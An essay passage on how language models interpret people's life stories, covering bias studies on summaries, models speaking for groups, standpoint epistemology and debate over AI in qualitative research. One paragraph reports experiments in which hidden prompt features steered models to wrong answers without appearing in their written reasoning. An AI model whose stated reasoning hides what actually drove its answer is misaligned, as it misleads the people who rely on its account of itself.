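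Three small models, whose developers let anyone download them, summarised each story five times and listed the person's core values. They then did the same with one extra sentence in the prompt, stating that the speaker was, for example, a Black woman. Because the story stayed the same, any consistent difference had to come from the label. For each value, the researchers counted the people for whom it appeared in at least one of the five summaries. If "hard work" appeared for 30 out of 50 white men without the label and for 35 with it, the shift would be (35 − 30)/50, or 10 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

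Telling the models that a speaker was a Black man made all three less likely to list personal growth or self-awareness among his values. When told the speaker's race and gender, one model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Without this information, the models most often listed resilience, family and personal growth. Those may be common American values, and the models had been asked how each person found meaning in life, a question that invites uplifting answers.

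Three psychology students who knew the interviews well read eight of them in full and judged the summaries. They repeatedly noticed that the models left out or played down painful events. Every summary of one interview left out a brother's death. The models entirely omitted a woman's long account of being molested as a child, possibly because developers train them to avoid such subjects. When a Black interviewee described growing up with few good experiences of white people, a model summarized this as a "hatred for white people".

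Subbiah and colleagues concede that many of the measured differences were small and some of these models might still be good enough to use. They could not send private interviews to the companies that run the largest models, so the findings may not hold for the system Ana is using. They also did not run the same tests on human summaries, and a hurried human reader might leave out a brother too. Still, the study is good evidence that a model's summary of a life can contain a point of view the person never expressed.

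Ana's story would be easy to distort in this way. "Resilience" implies that she has been coping with a misfortune, even though it sounds like a compliment. Researchers could use the same method to test how models read her, by giving a model her story twice, once with a sentence calling her Deaf and once with a sentence calling her hearing-impaired, and checking whether it attributes different reasons to her.

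Some variation between readings is harmless, which makes these tests difficult to interpret. In *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, Dörpinghaus and Tiemann asked four models, now well out of date, to divide texts into units of meaning, ten times each. ChatGPT-4 typically found 21 units in a Bible passage in German and 10 in the same passage in English. With a differently worded prompt, it typically found five in both. They conclude that such models have no coherent method of interpretation. Kommers and colleagues would object to the test, because they think several valid readings of a text can coexist, and they want evaluations to be repeated, involve people and consider the setting. But there is no good reason to find twice as many units in a passage because it is in German. Two readings of Ana's refusal are both worth having if each is supported by something she said, but she learns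 nothing from a difference that comes only from the wording of the prompt.

### When a model speaks for a group

The distortion can get worse when someone asks a model to speak as a member of a group. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models, now several generations old, with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They expected training to cause two faults. First, online writers seldom state their own identity, so when the word "blind" appears near an opinion, the writer is often a sighted person talking about blind people. Second, training rewards a model for likely continuations, which tends to make unusual ones rarer.

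For some groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' guesses about the group more than what its members said themselves. The answers also varied less than real people's. Changing the prompt and the way the models picked words reduced these problems but didn't remove them.

A model that answered as "a Deaf woman" might therefore give a hearing person's idea of one, and give much the same answer every time. It might attribute Ana's refusal entirely to Deaf pride and leave out that she was tired, or portray every Deaf woman as refusing. This is a strong reason not to ask a model to stand in for her, but a weaker reason to distrust a model that is given her own account. Her words can correct the stereotype, although the life-story summaries show that they don't always.

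### Who is in a position to know

*Standpoint epistemology*, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from Marxist ideas, is the view that social position affects what a person can know, especially about power. Ana has had to learn how hearing people think to get through school, hospitals and job interviews, while few hearing people have needed to learn how Deaf people think. She therefore has evidence about how both groups think, and good reason to pay attention to it.

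Disadvantaged groups also develop concepts that others lack. In the 1970s Tom Humphries, a Deaf scholar, coined the word "audism" for the belief that people are superior if they can hear or behave like those who can. A deaf patient who knows this word can describe a consultation that had previously just left her feeling bad. Most standpoint theorists add that people have to work to gain this advantage, usually together. Somebody can be deaf all her life without questioning what her teachers told her about sign language.

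The strong version of the theory holds that outsiders cannot know certain important things about a disadvantaged group's situation. The weak version holds that they are less likely to know them, because they have less evidence, fewer of the right concepts and less reason to look. The philosopher Emily Tilton (2024) argues in "'That's Above My Paygrade'" that the strong version is implausible and that it does political harm by giving the better-off an excuse for their ignorance. For example, a surgeon who says he could never understand what Ana's life is like may sound humble, but he is also excusing himself from reading anything by a Deaf author.

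Hearing people may never know what it is *like* to live as Ana does, as a defender of the strong version could argue. But most of the surgeon's mistakes don't come from lacking this phenomenal knowledge. He doesn't know that deaf adults often find hours of lip-reading exhausting, or that Ana hears his word "candidate" as a judgment on her present life. He could learn both by asking, which tends to work better than imagining himself in her place.

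The weak version fits what researchers have found about language models. A model has no social position in the ordinary sense, since no employer will ever refuse it a job for being deaf. But it learned from text written by far more hearing people than Deaf signers, so it can inherit hearing people's gaps in knowledge. Its training text probably also includes more work by Deaf authors than the surgeon has read. The problem is more that the model may not apply the concept of audism until Ana does than that it lacks the concept. Tilton's point about excuses also applies here, because a company that says its model could never understand Deaf people gives itself a reason not to improve how the model interprets them.

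The insider's view may not always be enough. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) holds that a good account needs both "experience-near" descriptions, which people use in living their lives, and "experience-distant" ones, which specialists use. The distinction comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. For example, a gambler talks of hitting it big, while an AI researcher talks of sparse rewards. The paper also reports an objection to its own proposal to use language models to describe culture on a large scale. The feminist theorist Donna Haraway argues that all knowledge is partial and comes from a particular position, and on her view such a system could impose a single way of seeing on many different communities while appearing neutral.

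### A dispute among researchers

In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries oppose using generative AI for methods such as *reflexive thematic analysis*. In this method, a researcher reads interviews many times, labels passages and gradually develops themes. She treats her own background as part of the method and must examine how it affects what she sees. Two researchers may find different themes in the same interviews, and both may have done good work.

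Glessmer (2026), who welcomed the letter on her blog, lists its three grounds: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research is work for humans, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content. The signatories present the last as mainly an ethical objection. The first two are easy to confuse but need different support. The first is a claim about machines, much like Pinell's. The second could be true even if machines understood people perfectly, because the method requires a researcher who can account for her own position.

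A model can write about its own biases, but there is reason to doubt what it writes. Zaghouani describes experiments in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to models' prompts. The features pushed the models towards wrong answers and lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, but did not appear in the models' written reasoning. Gadamer would say that people can't see all their own prejudices either. But colleagues who know a researcher can question her, and over the years she can come to see what she used to miss. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that researchers who use a model should test it and publish a "positionality portrait" of its tendencies, which seems more trustworthy than asking the model to describe them.

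The replies mostly object to rejecting generative AI outright. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, say that refusing it entirely could stop methods from developing and cut qualitative researchers off from other fields. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also opposes a categorical ban. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI is not one method, since researchers can configure many open models themselves, and argue that these models can support reflexive work.

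The Times Higher Education opinion piece *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* is harsher. It objects to the letter's claim that generative AI is "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis" and warns that excluding such tools affects whose experiences institutions hear about. The warning is fair, because a researcher can read only so many interviews. But the title's contrast between identity and reason is too simple. The signatories argue that the researcher's identity affects the analysis, which is a reason to reject AI, whether or not it is a good enough one.

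In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares the signatories' main concerns but doesn't think they justify rejecting every use of generative AI. She distinguishes analysis led by an AI system from analysis led by a person. Suppose a hearing researcher has interviewed forty Deaf women about implants. If she uploads the transcripts and tidies up the themes the model returns, the model has led the analysis, and the letter's objections apply in full. If she develops her own themes first and then asks the model for passages that don't fit them, she can look up each passage and judge for herself. This second use seems to pose no problem for understanding, though the environmental objection remains.

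Even then, the model's reading may have the same gaps as hers. If she expects stories about overcoming deafness and the model tends to interpret accounts that way too, its reading may not help her see that Ana's story is different. A Deaf colleague would probably notice, so the colleague is a better second reader for this study than the model.
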